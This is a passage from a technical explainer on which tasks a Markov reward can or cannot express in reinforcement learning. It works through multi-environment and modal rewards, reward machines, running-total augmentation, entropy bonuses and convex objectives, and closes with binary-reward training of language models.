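A designer may also want one reward to work in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.6 that, for finitely many environments with the same states and actions, an efficient algorithm can find such a reward or report that none exists. The task in each environment amounts to a list of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy, so the designer can combine the lists and solve them as one problem.

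Their Theorem 4.7 shows that sometimes no single reward works in every environment, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. The proof uses two environments with three states and two actions, which can be pictured as two buildings, each with a lift and two floors. A robot starts in the lift, which takes it upstairs or downstairs with equal probability, whichever button it presses. Each floor has a red button and a green one. In the first building, red keeps the robot on its floor and green moves it to the other floor. In the second building, the buttons have the opposite effects. Alice wants the robot to press red upstairs and green downstairs, and she does not care what it presses in the lift.

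In the first building, a robot that follows these instructions ends up upstairs and stays there. In the second it ends up downstairs. If Alice gives 1 for each step upstairs, −1 for each step downstairs and 0 in the lift, the values are:

| Upstairs | Downstairs | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | green (acceptable) | 8.1 | −8.1 |
| red | red | 0 | 0 |
| green | green | 0 | 0 |
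| green | red | −8.1 | 8.1 |

Reversing the signs gives a reward that works in the second building but fails in the first. No reward that depends only on the current state works in both. In the first building, the acceptable policies spend 8.55 discounted steps upstairs and 0.45 downstairs, and the policies with both buttons swapped do the reverse. The acceptable policies therefore get a higher return only if the reward is higher upstairs than downstairs. In the second building, the acceptable policies get a higher return only if the reward is lower upstairs.

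The proof assumes that Alice's rewards depend only on the state, and the example fails without this assumption. If she could instead give a reward of 1 for pressing red upstairs and green downstairs, and 0 otherwise, the acceptable policies would be worth 9 in both buildings and all others would be worth less. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on the action or the next state.

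For acceptable sets under the equal criterion, no such case exists as long as every policy visits every state. Lists of permitted actions then describe every set that passes. Skalse and Abate build a reward of 0 and −1 from these lists without using the transition probabilities, so the same reward works in every environment of this kind.

Even if a reward can express a ranking of policies in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both. Suppose Alice has a robot that vacuums or mops every morning and evening. She ranks vacuum–vacuum first and mop–mop last, with the two mixed policies tied in between. Let m be the extra reward for vacuuming instead of mopping in the morning, and e the extra reward in the evening. The mixed policies tie only if m = γe, because evenings come one step later. Alice can choose m = 0.9 and e = 1 in an environment with γ = 0.9,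 or m = 0.5 and e = 1 in one with γ = 0.5. But a single reward for both environments would need m = 0.9e and m = 0.5e, so m and e would both be zero and all four policies would tie. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help, because evening always follows morning and morning always follows evening.

### Being able to return

In the lift example, Alice wanted the same actions in both buildings. Other instructions require different behaviour in different environments. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must stay where returning is possible, but it need not return. They call such tasks modal, after the distinction in philosophy between what is the case and what could or must be.

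An ordinary reward assigns a number to a state and an action. A modal reward assigns a number to a state, an action and the environment's complete transition function, so it can depend on where the agent could go. A modal reward is vacuous if a single ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way in every environment. The modal reward's numbers may still change with the environment, for instance by a constant factor, as long as the two rankings match in each one.

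Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 has two parts. For any modal reward and any one environment, there is an ordinary reward that ranks all policies in the same way. Unless the modal reward is vacuous, no single ordinary reward does this in every environment. Both parts follow almost directly from the definitions. The first holds because inserting the known transition function into the modal reward leaves a function of the state and the action. The second restates the definition of a non-vacuous modal reward. The theorem therefore matters only if some natural tasks are not vacuous, and an example with a door shows that some are not.

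The robot starts in a hall, where it can stay or enter a storeroom. In the storeroom, it can stay or try to leave. In one house, trying to leave takes it back to the hall. In the other, the door locks behind it, so it remains in the storeroom even if it tries to leave. Alice wants the robot to clean the storeroom, but only if it can get back to the hall. Her modal reward is 0 in the hall. In the storeroom, it is 1 per step if the robot could still reach the hall and −1 if it could not.

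| Policy | Door does not lock | Door locks |
|---|---|---|
| stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| enter, then stay | 9 | −9 |
| enter, then try to leave | 4.74 | −9 |

Alice can use an ordinary reward of 1 or −1 for each step in the storeroom for either house alone, but no single ordinary reward works for both houses. A robot that enters the storeroom and stays there has frequencies of 1 for entering and 9 for staying in both houses, whether or not the door would let it out. A robot that stays in the hall also has the same frequencies in both. Any ordinary reward must therefore rank these two policies in the same order in both houses, but Alice wants opposite orders.

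This failure has the same cause as the one in the night-time example. The houses differ only in what would happen if the robot tried to leave, and neither policy ever tries. The complete histories also match, so a single reward that depended on the whole history would fail too. Pitis notes more generally that it is unclear whether to judge a trajectory by "what could have happened" or by what did happen.

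### Whether the designer knows the environment

Skalse and Abate argue that having a separate reward for each environment is not good enough. To write such a reward for "always be able to return", Alice would have to list by hand every state from which the start is reachable, which takes work and detailed knowledge of the environment. They think this goes against the spirit of reinforcement learning, where much of the point is to specify tasks for environments nobody has described in advance.

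However, a designer often knows the environment, for example when it is a board game or a simulator that she wrote. Abel and colleagues assume that Alice knows it, and point out that she may know every detail while Bob still has to learn by interacting with it. Subramani and colleagues also compare ways of specifying objectives within one environment at a time, so the designer may choose a new reward for each environment. Alice does not have to make the list by hand either. If she has a table of possible transitions, a computer can work backwards from the start state to find every state from which the robot can reach it.

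Knowing several environments can even be an advantage. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a teacher who conveys a reward to a learner through demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible. Their method first chooses environments that rule out different rewards, then the feedback to give in each. Learners taught this way did better in new environments than learners given the same amount of feedback spread uniformly. However, the method assumes that one reward is correct for all the environments. In the example of the two houses, perfect feedback from Alice would leave only rewards that score staying in the hall and staying in the storeroom equally.

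The reply is weakest when the designer knows a simulator but not the place where the agent will work. For this situation, Skalse and Abate recommend telling an agent to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly reach one. A simulator may underestimate the risk, and the broader rule leaves a margin for error. But a modal reward does not remove the problem by itself, because someone or something still has to find out what is possible in the real house. If the storeroom door locks there but not in the simulator, a modal reward that Alice computes from the simulator is still 1 for the storeroom, and the robot still goes in.

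Skalse and Abate sketch a way for the agent to do this. While learning its main task, the agent also learns how well it could do at a second task, which gives a reward of 1 whenever it enters the start state and has a discount factor close to 1. The best achievable value of the second task is high in states from which the agent can return to the start and 0 in states from which it can't. The agent then multiplies its ordinary reward by a function of this value that is close to 1 when the value is high and 0 when the value is 0. In the house with the locking door, a reward of 1 per step in the storeroom becomes 0. Alice also has to give a small reward for staying in the hall, such as 0.1 per step, because otherwise the robot would be indifferent between staying there and locking itself in.

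Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but they leave building and testing it to future work. That condition is a problem in the door example, because a robot that does not know whether the door locks has to enter the storeroom to find out, and if the door locks, the robot has already broken the rule.

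## Tasks that depend on what happened earlier

In the exclusive-or example, Alice wants the robot's evening job to depend on its morning job. Many everyday instructions also depend on earlier events. "Keep going the way you started" depends on an earlier move, and "stop gambling once you are ahead" depends on the winnings so far. A scalar Markov reward can depend on such facts only if the current state records them.

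### Never turning round

A robot patrols a ring of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2 in clockwise order. It starts in cell 0 and at each step moves one cell clockwise or anticlockwise. Alice doesn't mind which way it goes as long as it never turns round, so of the eight policies, she accepts "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" and rejects the other six. This is a small version of "always move the same direction", the grid-world task of Abel and colleagues.

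As in the grid, both acceptable policies would have to be optimal from every cell. Skalse and Abate note that a policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. All eight policies would therefore be optimal.

The frequencies show what a reward misses. Suppose that one robot tosses a fair coin before it starts, then goes clockwise forever on heads and anticlockwise forever on tails. A second robot also picks its first direction with a fair coin. With probability 0.631 it then shuttles between cell 0 and the neighbour it has reached. With probability 0.369 it shuttles between cells 1 and 2 instead. With γ = 0.9, both robots have these frequencies:

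| | cell 0 | cell 1 | cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clockwise | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.49 |
| anticlockwise | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.66 |

The first robot never turns round, while the second turns round at every step, starting no later than its third move. Every scalar Markov reward gives them the same value.

In a grid with walls, the task can also fail for the same reason as in the night-time example. A robot that always moves left reaches the wall and never enters most of the grid. A policy that moves left in this row and up everywhere else produces the same history, but Alice rejects it. Letting the robot start in any cell solves this problem, but the argument about mixing actions still applies. On the ring, both acceptable policies visit every cell, so the failure comes only from the missing memory.

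### Limiting the chance of a low total

Memory also matters when a designer cares about how much the total reward varies as well as its average. Suppose an agent makes two choices. Each time, it can take a safe option that gives a reward of 1 or a risky one that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, and the state records only whether the agent is making its first or second choice. Alice accepts a policy if the total reward reaches 2 with a probability of at least 0.7.

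| Policy | Possible totals | Chance of at least 2 | Expected total | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe–safe | 2 | 1 | 2 | accepts |
| safe–risky | 1 or 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | rejects |
| risky–safe | 1 or 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | rejects |
| risky–risky | 0, 3 or 6 | 0.75 | 3 | accepts |

The acceptable policies again lie at opposite corners of a rectangle, so, as with exclusive or, no Markov reward can put both ahead.

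Under Alice's rule, the right second choice depends on the first. After a safe choice, the agent has 1, and another safe choice is certain to bring it to 2. If it gambles first and loses, it has 0 and can reach 2 only by gambling again.

A threshold is a rather special objective, and economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function instead, under which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate point out that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble has the higher expected payout. A concave function of money can represent this preference.

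The square root is one such function. If Alice ranks policies by the expected square root of the total, safe–safe scores 1.41, risky–risky scores 1.48, and the two policies with one gamble both score 1.50. She wants the agent to gamble exactly once and does not care when. Her preference is an exclusive or, so no Markov reward makes both one-gamble policies better than the other two.

### Why another reward cannot bend the total

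For most discount factors, Alice cannot make large returns count for less by designing a second reward whose return (the discounted sum of rewards along a single path) is a concave function of the return from her original payouts. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 shows that if two rewards rank all infinite sequences of state–action pairs in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. The second reward can therefore change only the scale and the zero point.

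No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the standard risk-averse utilities along every path. For a return G, these include the exponential utility 1 − e^(−αG), the logarithm of G, powers of G such as the square root, and the quadratic G − αG², where α sets the degree of risk aversion.

The theorem has a short proof that uses only sequences made up of two state–action pairs, the one with the highest original reward and the one with the lowest. Let w be the discounted number of times the first pair occurs. The discounted count for the second is then 1/(1 − γ) − w. Both the old and the new return change by a fixed amount for each unit of w, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line.

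When γ is at least 0.5, w can take every value from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), much as binary digits can express every number between 0 and 1. These sequences therefore cover every possible old return, so any other sequence has the same old return as one of them. Because the two rewards rank sequences the same way, the two must also have the same new return, so the other sequence lies on the same line.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but γ does need some lower limit. For example, when γ = 0.1, a reward of 0, 1 or 2 for three actions ranks all sequences the same way as a reward of 0, 1 or 1.5 for the same actions, yet no change of scale and zero point turns one reward into the other. The rankings match because the first step at which two sequences differ decides which has the higher return under both rewards, and all later steps together are worth too little to reverse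 it. The open question has little practical importance, since designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

The theorem assumes that the rewards agree on every sequence of state–action pairs, including sequences that the environment can never produce. Skalse and Abate describe an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and rewards stop at the ends of the branches. The final state then identifies the whole path, so Alice can choose the last reward to make the total equal any function of the original return. They object that she would need to know the environment in detail and that the reward would not carry over to another environment.

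A second gap between the theorem and a designer's problem is that the theorem is about single paths, whereas Alice compares policies. Some risk-averse rankings of policies do have a Markov reward. Suppose Alice uses the exponential utility with α = 1 in the example with two choices. She then prefers policies with a lower expected value of e^(−total). Because the two payouts are independent, this expected value is the product of two factors, one for each choice. The factor is 0.368 for a safe choice and 0.525 for a risky one.

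Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. A reward of 1 for each safe choice and 0.64 for each risky one, whatever the gamble pays, therefore ranks the four policies exactly as the exponential utility does. This works here because the result of one gamble does not affect what follows. It does not work for the square-root utility, which produced the exclusive-or pattern in the same environment.

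### Paying for how two steps relate

All these tasks become easier if the reward can depend on the past. For the vacuuming and mopping robot, Alice can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does a different job from the previous one, and 0 otherwise. The first step earns 0 because no job precedes it. On the ring, she can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot moves in the same direction as in the previous step.

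| Task | Reward of 1 for | Acceptable policies | Other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| each job in exactly one state | a change of job | 9 and 9 | 0 and 0 |
| never turning round | a repeated direction | 9 and 9 | 0.9 for two, 0 for four |

Both rewards meet even the strict equal criterion. The two ring policies with a value of 0.9 go past the first neighbouring cell before they start shuttling, so they repeat a direction once.

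Neither reward is Markov in the original states, but each becomes Markov if Alice adds the previous action to the state, which is called state augmentation. "Evening" then becomes two states, "evening after vacuuming" and "evening after mopping", and she can give a reward of 1 for mopping in the first and for vacuuming in the second. The tree-shaped exception to Theorem 2 relies on the same idea, because only one history leads to each state in a tree.

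The repair is consistent with the theorem of Abel and colleagues because they take the states as given. They leave history-based rewards aside partly because such rewards raise the question of whether the states must change too. Whether a reward can express a task therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state.

Alice could record the entire past, but the number of possible pasts grows very fast. With two actions per step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 actions. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A practical method has to discard most of the past and keep what affects the reward.

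### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, a widely used way to do this, in 2018. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, and two functions. At each step, one function gives the next memory state and the other gives the reward, based on events in the environment. In most versions, a labelling function translates what happens in the environment into these events, such as "the robot has mopped".

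The earlier rule about wet floors, that a robot working three times a day must not vacuum after mopping until the next day, shows how this works. A reward machine needs just two states, dry and wet:

| Machine state | Job | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | vacuum | 0 | dry |
| dry | mop | 0 | wet |
| wet | mop | 0 | wet |
| wet | vacuum | −1 | wet |

Suppose the robot mops in the morning, vacuums in the afternoon and mops in the evening. The machine starts the day in the dry state, and the morning's mopping moves it to the wet state. Vacuuming in the afternoon then earns −1 and leaves the machine in the wet state. Mopping in the evening earns 0, and the machine returns to the dry state, as it always does after the evening's job.

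With γ = 0.9, each of the four acceptable policies has a value of 0, and the four unacceptable ones range from −2.99 to −6.31. The worst is to mop in the morning and vacuum for the rest of the day, which breaks the rule twice.

To learn from these rewards, the robot needs to know both the time of day and the machine state. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) explains that the reward is Markov in this pair, although the machine state depends on the history. With the pair, Alice can also write the rule as a list of permitted jobs, which she could not do using the time of day alone. She can permit both jobs when the floor is dry and only mopping when it is wet.

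Standard learning algorithms then work with few changes. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state. The version for reward machines keeps one such table for every machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to visit one office, then another, and then return to its starting point. It earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching these places in the right order. The same office can therefore have a different value depending on which visits the robot has already made.

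The method can update both tables from a single step. If the robot vacuums while the floor is dry, it can use the machine's rules to work out what the same action would have earned on a wet floor. Krug and Neider prove that their version of the algorithm converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof treats each pair of environment state and machine state as one state of a larger, ordinary Markov decision process. The guarantee does not cover the version that replaces the tables with neural networks.

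Reward machines cannot express every task. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives and find that reward machines and linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements with "always" and "eventually", can each express some tasks that the other cannot. They also find that none of the 17 is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

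### Keeping a running total

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. For Alice's two gambles this does not matter, because only a few totals are possible. For longer tasks, she can add the total itself to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, develop this approach, which they call stock augmentation. The stock is a running total that starts at a number the designer chooses. When the agent receives a reward r, the stock changes from c to

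(c + r) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock comparable with the rewards still to come. If the agent is 1 short of its target and γ is 0.9, it needs a reward of 1.11 at the next step to make up the difference, because that reward is discounted to nine tenths of its value. At any step t, the starting stock plus the entire return equals γᵗ times the sum of the current stock and the return from then on. The agent can therefore judge its final result from the current stock and future rewards, without remembering each past reward.

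In the example with two gambles, Alice can start the stock at −1.5 and aim to finish above 0. Totals are whole numbers, so she succeeds exactly when the total is at least 2. After a safe choice the stock is −0.5, and another safe choice is certain to make it positive. After a lost gamble the stock is still −1.5, and only a second gamble can make it positive. If Alice gives a reward of 1 for finishing above 0 and 0 otherwise, each policy's value is its chance of finishing above 0. The acceptable policies then have values of 1 and 0.75, and the other two have values of 0.5.

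An agent that sees the running total can also do better than any of the four original policies. With the square-root utility, the best of those had an expected utility of 1.50. The agent can gamble first, then gamble again if it wins and play safe if it loses, which raises the expected utility to 1.55. A policy that depends only on whether the choice is the first or second cannot adjust to the first result.

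For more complicated problems, Ávila Pires and colleagues extend dynamic programming, which computes good policies by improving estimates one step at a time. Ordinary dynamic programming keeps an expected return for each state, whereas their method keeps the whole distribution of returns for each pair of state and stock, and selects actions according to the designer's objective for that distribution. The method can optimise the expected value of any function of the total reward if the process ends within a fixed number of steps and has no discounting.

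Earlier work had found that only exponential utilities were possible in this setting without the stock. The calculation with the two gambles suggests why exponentials work. Adding a past total to the return multiplies every option's exponential term by the same factor, so the agent can forget the total without changing its choice.

The guarantees are weaker for discounted processes that can go on forever. The method still works for some risk-averse objectives, such as improving the average of the worst outcomes, but it can fail when the objective is to exceed a threshold. Ávila Pires and colleagues give an example in which the agent can either wait for a reward of 0 or stop and collect 1, and it tries to maximise the chance of a return above 0. Stopping after any finite number of waits is just as good as stopping immediately, because the discounted reward is still positive. The method can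 therefore choose to wait at every step, so the agent never collects the reward.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network agent on these principles and tested it in small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores, depending on the stock it started with. Abel and Ho see stock augmentation as a way to express goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

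### What memory costs

The agent has to observe the reward machine's memory. Suppose Alice uses the reward machine for wet floors but shows the robot only the time of day. The reward still ranks the eight policies correctly, but it is harder to learn from. If the robot experiments with mopping in the morning, vacuuming in the evening sometimes earns 0 and sometimes −1, for no reason it can observe. Its estimate of the value of evening vacuuming then depends on what it has recently done in the mornings. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding a perfect machine state to the agent's observations makes the environment Markov again.

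In practice the machine state is rarely perfect, because something has to recognise the events. Designers have usually written a labelling function by hand for each environment, and Krug and Neider consider this a major obstacle to using reward machines. Their symbolic reward machines replace the labelling function with conditions tested directly on the environment's state, such as whether a coordinate lies between 2 and 3.

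In *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a language model writes the reward machine from a description of the task in ordinary language, and a model that can interpret images identifies the events. The generated machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 runs, and in the other six it was malformed. When the language model received the expert's list of possible events, all 120 machines were correct.

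Parac and Ardon tested learning separately, using reward machines that experts had written. In one task, an agent in a simulated 3D room had to pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball. With a reward machine, it succeeded in 93% of attempts, compared with 37% to 44% for three methods without one. Those methods used recurrent neural networks, which can carry information from one step to the next, so having some form of memory was not enough to match an agent whose memory and rewards followed the structure of the task.

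Errors in recognising events can remove much of this advantage. In one simulation, a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window, then lock both. It succeeded 53% of the time when an image model labelled the events, compared with 97% when it received the correct labels. The image model was particularly poor at detecting whether the drawer and window were closed.

Parac and Ardon reduce the damage from unreliable labels by giving the agent a probability for each machine state instead of a single best guess. This raised the success rate from 59% to 98% on the task of opening the drawer and the window. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also addresses unreliable labels.

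A reward machine with k states also multiplies the number of environment states by up to k. In the wet floor example, three times of day become five reachable combinations rather than six, because the floor is always dry in the morning. Tracking a running total can require many more states. After ten payouts of 0, 1 or 3, an undiscounted total is a whole number between 0 and 30. With discounting, the order of the payouts also matters, and there can be as many as 59,049 different totals.

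More states also mean more policies. Alice sorted eight policies for the wet floor, but a robot that can see both the time and the machine state has 32. Her reward now ranks all of them, including those she never considered. The extra policies are harmless here because any policy that avoids vacuuming a wet floor follows her rule. In general, though, she has to check that the reward still reflects what she wants when the agent can react to its own past.

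Alice or someone else also has to decide which parts of the past should matter. Krug and Neider's method can learn a reward machine from experience. It starts with a one-state machine and, whenever the rewards contradict the machine's predictions, searches for the smallest machine that fits all the contradictory episodes so far. But the environment must already give rewards that depend on the history, so the method can only recover a rule that someone has built into those rewards.

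A plausible choice of memory can be slightly wrong. Suppose Alice records only the previous job and gives −1 whenever the robot vacuums directly after mopping, forgetting that the floor dries overnight. A robot that mops in the evening and vacuums the next morning loses a point every day, although this is acceptable. Two of her four acceptable policies fall to −2.69, while never mopping and always mopping stay at 0. All four still score higher than the unacceptable policies, so the reward meets the range criterion, but a robot that maximises it will either always mop or never mop.

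## Choosing at random in fixed proportions

So far, Alice has accepted only deterministic policies, but sometimes she wants an agent to be unpredictable. In rock, paper, scissors, an observant opponent can beat anyone who favours one move, so she may want the agent to play each move with probability 1/3. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy. The theorem of Abel and colleagues doesn't cover this example, because they let Alice sort only deterministic policies.

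### An even mix of three moves

The simplest version has one state and three actions. Write p(rock), p(paper) and p(scissors) for the probabilities with which the agent plays each move, and r(rock), r(paper) and r(scissors) for the rewards. With γ = 0.9, the visitation frequencies are ten times the probabilities, so the value is

V = 10 × [p(rock) × r(rock) + p(paper) × r(paper) + p(scissors) × r(scissors)]

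The bracket is a weighted average of the three rewards. It equals the highest reward only if the agent never plays a move with a lower one. The even mix uses all three moves, so it is optimal only if the three rewards are equal. In that case every policy is optimal, including always playing rock.

A reward can therefore make the even mix optimal, but not the only optimal policy. The same holds in larger environments. Skalse and Abate's lists of permitted actions specify which actions an optimal policy may take in each state, but not how often it takes them.

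An alternative is to give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the opponent is a fixed part of the environment and plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 0.25 per round on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so the agent should always play paper. If the opponent plays each move equally often, all three moves earn 0 on average and every policy ties. Randomising helps only against an opponent who adapts to the agent's habits. Against such an opponent, the average reward for playing paper depends on how often the agent plays it, which cannot happen in a fixed environment.

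### A minimum share for every move

Alice might be less exact and accept any policy that plays each move with probability at least 0.28. The possible mixes form a triangle, with each corner standing for always playing one move. The acceptable mixes form a smaller triangle in the middle, with about 2.6% of the area.

```
           rock
            /\
           /  \
          /    \
         /      \
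        /        \
       /          \
      /            \
     /      /\      \
    /      /__\      \
   /                  \
  /                    \
 /______________________\
paper              scissors
```

Unacceptable mixes surround the acceptable ones, so no straight line can separate them. Whatever rewards Alice chooses, one of the three corners has the highest value, and she rejects all three. Some unacceptable policy therefore always scores at least as high as every acceptable one, so the set fails the range criterion.

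A minimum of 0.01 would also fail, because it is enough that Alice rejects every deterministic policy. In every environment, the corners of the polytope come from deterministic policies, so a randomising policy can never have a higher value than the best deterministic policy.

A single reward can express a minimum for one move. If Alice wants rock at least half the time, she can give 1 for rock and 0 for the other moves, and the acceptable policies are exactly those with a value of at least 5. An agent that maximises this reward will always play rock, which her rule allows. The rule with three minimums needs three such conditions at once, for example three separate rewards, each with its own threshold.

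### Rewarding variety over time

Rewards that depend on the past repaired the tasks in the previous section, so Alice might try one here. Suppose she gives a single reward of 1 if the agent's first three moves are all different. An agent without memory earns it with probability

6 × p(rock) × p(paper) × p(scissors)

The chance that three moves in a row all differ is highest at the even mix, where it is 0.22, so the even mix is the only optimal policy among those without memory. But an agent that remembers its moves can earn the reward every time by repeating rock, paper, scissors, which gives Alice variety but not unpredictability. Adding the past moves to the state makes the reward Markov again, and some deterministic policy is then optimal.

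Subramani and colleagues compare objectives by how they rank memoryless policies, and they use a similar example with one state and three actions. The requirement "each action occurs eventually", which can be written in linear temporal logic, holds with probability 1 if all three actions have positive probability, and with probability 0 otherwise. A policy that plays rock 98% of the time and the other two moves 1% each therefore satisfies it as well as the even mix does.

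### A bonus for entropy

A more direct repair is to score the probabilities themselves. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

The sum runs over the actions, and an action with probability 0 contributes 0. Suppose Alice sets all rewards to 0 and adds the entropy of the agent's action probabilities at each step. The value is then 10 × H(p):

| Probabilities of rock, paper and scissors | Entropy | Value |
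|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 6.93 |
| 0.44, 0.28, 0.28 | 1.074 | 10.74 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 10.99 |

The even mix has entropy ln 3, and no other mix reaches this. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the moves with positive probability:

H(p) − ln 3 = Σ p(a) × ln[1 / (3 × p(a))]

≤ Σ p(a) × [1 / (3 × p(a)) − 1]

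= Σ [1/3 − p(a)]

≤ 0

The first inequality is an equality only if every move in the sum has probability 1/3, so the even mix is the unique optimum.

Alice can also ask for other proportions. If she gives a reward of ln 2, about 0.69, for rock and 0 for the other moves, the best policy plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. With a weight α on the entropy, the best probabilities are proportional to e^(reward/α), so Alice can choose rewards to get any proportions in which every move has positive probability.

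An entropy bonus does not separate acceptable from unacceptable policies when each of the three probabilities must be at least 0.28. The mix 0.27, 0.365, 0.365 breaks this rule, yet its entropy of 1.089 is higher than that of the acceptable mix 0.44, 0.28, 0.28. If the bonus at each step is instead the smallest of the three probabilities, the acceptable policies are exactly those with a value of at least 2.8.

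Both bonuses are examples of what Subramani and colleagues call regularised reinforcement learning. The objective at each step is the usual reward minus α times a function F of the action probabilities in the current state, and the designer may choose any F.

In environments with several states, the bonus also affects where the agent goes. Suppose an agent starts in a hall and turns left into a room with three actions or right into a room with only one, and then stays there. It can collect an entropy bonus worth 10.99 in the left room and none in the right. The best policy turns left with odds of 19,683 to 1, even if Alice wanted both turns to be equally likely. She can correct this with a reward of −ln 3 per step in the left room, which cancels the bonus there.

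In the comparison by Subramani and colleagues, regularised objectives can express every ranking of policies that Markov rewards can, because the designer can set α to 0, but they still cannot express the exclusive-or ranking. For a deterministic policy, F depends only on which action the policy takes, so the bonus is one fixed amount for vacuuming and another for mopping, which a Markov reward could already include. An entropy bonus is 0 for every deterministic policy, so it leaves their ranking unchanged. Regularised objectives therefore fix the failure with random choices but not the one with memory. Regularised objectives and reward machines can each express tasks that the other cannot.

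### Curved functions of the frequencies

In convex reinforcement learning, the objective can be a curved function of all the visitation frequencies. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem as minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function. This is the same as maximising a concave (hill-shaped) function, whose peak can lie inside the polytope. Copying an expert's visitation frequencies and exploring an environment as evenly as possible are both examples.

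Playing against an adaptive opponent is another. If the opponent knows the agent's probabilities and chooses the best reply, the agent's average result per round is the smallest of these three differences:

- p(paper) − p(scissors), if the opponent plays rock
- p(scissors) − p(rock), if the opponent plays paper
- p(rock) − p(paper), if the opponent plays scissors

The differences add up to 0, so the smallest is negative unless all three are 0, which happens only at the even mix. The smallest of several linear functions is concave, so Alice can use the smallest difference as her objective instead of entropy.

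Zahavy and colleagues prove in their first lemma that some convex problems have no equivalent fixed reward, which agrees with the counterexample even though the paper's title seems to conflict with it. They argue, as above, that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas for some objectives, such as entropy, no deterministic policy is optimal. They solve the problem with a reward that changes from round to round.

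They treat the task as a game between two algorithms. One chooses a reward, and the other uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for it. In one version, the reward for each action is the slope of the objective at the average of all earlier policies, so actions that would improve the average most earn the most. If Alice wants to minimise the squared distance from the even mix, the reward for a move is, up to a constant factor, 1/3 minus its average share so far:

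| Round | Average shares before the round | Rewards (rock, paper, scissors) | A best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0, 0, 0 | always rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | always paper |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.17, −0.17, 0.33 | always scissors |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | any |

Each round's policy is deterministic, and only the average of these policies is even. Once the average is right, the rewards are all equal, so an agent that saw only the final reward would have no reason to play evenly. With suitable algorithms, the average policy's shortfall from the best possible score shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds.

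Alice should have the agent draw a new move at every step, using the average shares as probabilities. If the agent instead picks one of the three policies at random before it starts and then follows it forever, its expected visitation frequencies are still even, but the opponent knows its move from the second round on. An objective that depends only on these frequencies has the same value for both procedures.

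Subramani and colleagues place objectives that can be any function of visitation frequencies near the top of their comparison, and describe convex reinforcement learning as a restricted case of them. Unlike an entropy bonus, a curved function of the frequencies can express exclusive or. Suppose Alice gives the vacuuming and mopping robot a reward of 0.19 for mopping in the morning and 0.211 for mopping in the evening. The two acceptable policies then have a value of 1, while vacuum–vacuum has 0 and mop–mop has 2. If she scores each policy by minus the squared distance of its value from 1, the acceptable policies score 0 and the other two score −1. However, a robot that tosses a new coin for each job also scores 0, because a concave function never scores the midpoint of two policies below both of them.

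### Language models that repeat one correct answer

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they score one answer at a time during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on mathematics and programming, a program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If we treat a whole answer as one action, each question is an environment with a single state. A developer may also want the model to find several different solutions, but this variety is a property of the model's distribution of answers rather than of any single answer.

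When several answers are correct, a model that always repeats one of them earns the same reward as a model that spreads its probability over all of them, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. When only one answer is correct and the model is unsure which, always giving the most likely answer earns more on average than varying the answer. *UpSkill* (2026) uses the example of a model that gives "yes" a 70% chance of being right and "no" 30%. If these chances are accurate, always answering "yes" earns 0.7 on average, while answering "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time earns 0.58.

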